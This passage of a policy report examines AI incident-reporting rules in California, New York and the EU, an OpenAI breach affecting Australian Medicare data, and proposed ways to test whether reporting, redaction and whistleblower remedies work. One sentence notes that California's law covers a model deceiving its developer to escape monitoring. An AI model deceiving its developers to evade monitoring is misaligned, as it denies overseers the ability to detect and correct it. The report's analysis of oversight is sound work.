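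| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state government |
| The EU's code of practice | In use, alongside a legal duty that began in August 2025 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

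OpenAI's own deadlines might not have helped Australia. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, cases that may require the company to notify someone outside it can go on the "slow track", which has no timetable. The cases in which outsiders most need a warning may therefore have no deadline. Kwon has since told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI will immediately notify anyone affected by a breach.

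The laws are weak in a different way, because they cover few incidents. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. It counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably met neither condition. New York's law, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the posts on the German wiki fit none of the European categories cleanly either. OpenAI knew the Californian and European rules well, since three weeks before the breach it had published a document explaining how its practices aligned with both (OpenAI, 2026).

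If Australia had a rule like the European one and the breach counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it did. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. It might even lengthen that stage at another company, since a developer could avoid becoming aware of incidents, and so having to report them, by not searching its records. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records and search them.

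The authorities must also be able to act on the reports they receive. Services Australia, for example, was legally required to assess possible breaches of personal data within 30 days, but according to IDM, auditors found that it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Reports under the Californian and European rules go to officials rather than the public, so other organisations that use the same AI system may not hear of the danger. California's emergency office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but these will help researchers more than anyone facing an urgent risk.

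### How to tell whether the remedies work

A count of published incidents would be a poor measure. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents one year and reports 20, then has 60 the next year and reports 30. Reports rise by half although the developer has become both safer and more open. A critic who saw only the reports would conclude that things were getting worse.

Investigators could better estimate how many incidents a developer's log is missing by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose the developer logs 40 incidents and an outside team finds 20, of which 12 are already in the developer's log. The developer has found 12 of the outside team's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all incidents, there were about 67 (40 / 0.6), and about 27 are missing from its log. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same obvious incidents.

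Investigators could then record how long each logged incident took to reach the people affected, the regulator and the public. Comparing these delays before and after a law takes effect would show whether its deadline makes a difference, provided that the investigators also check for incidents the company has stopped logging. Government agencies could be tested more directly with an unannounced drill, in which an authorised tester sends a realistic notice to an agency's public inbox and times how long it takes to reach someone who can act. The baseline is OpenAI's email, which took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

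Redactions are testable too, because most trade secrets lose their value over time. California requires developers to keep unredacted versions for five years when they publish redacted safety documents. After three years, a panel could open a random sample and judge whether the redactions had hidden anything that would have changed a reader's conclusions. Whistleblower channels are harder to assess, since a lack of reports can mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to report problems. An anonymous staff survey could help distinguish the two. If 15% of safety staff said they had seen a serious problem that nobody passed on, while the official channel had received no reports, the channel would be failing.

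The hardest test will be incidents that outsiders discover first. For each one, investigators should ask whether the embedded evaluators had access to the relevant records, whether they noticed the problem, and whether the company let them publish it. The answers can show whether evaluators need wider access or a contract that gives them more freedom to publish. If outsiders keep finding incidents as large as the one on the wiki before the developer or its evaluators mention them, the new arrangements will have changed little.
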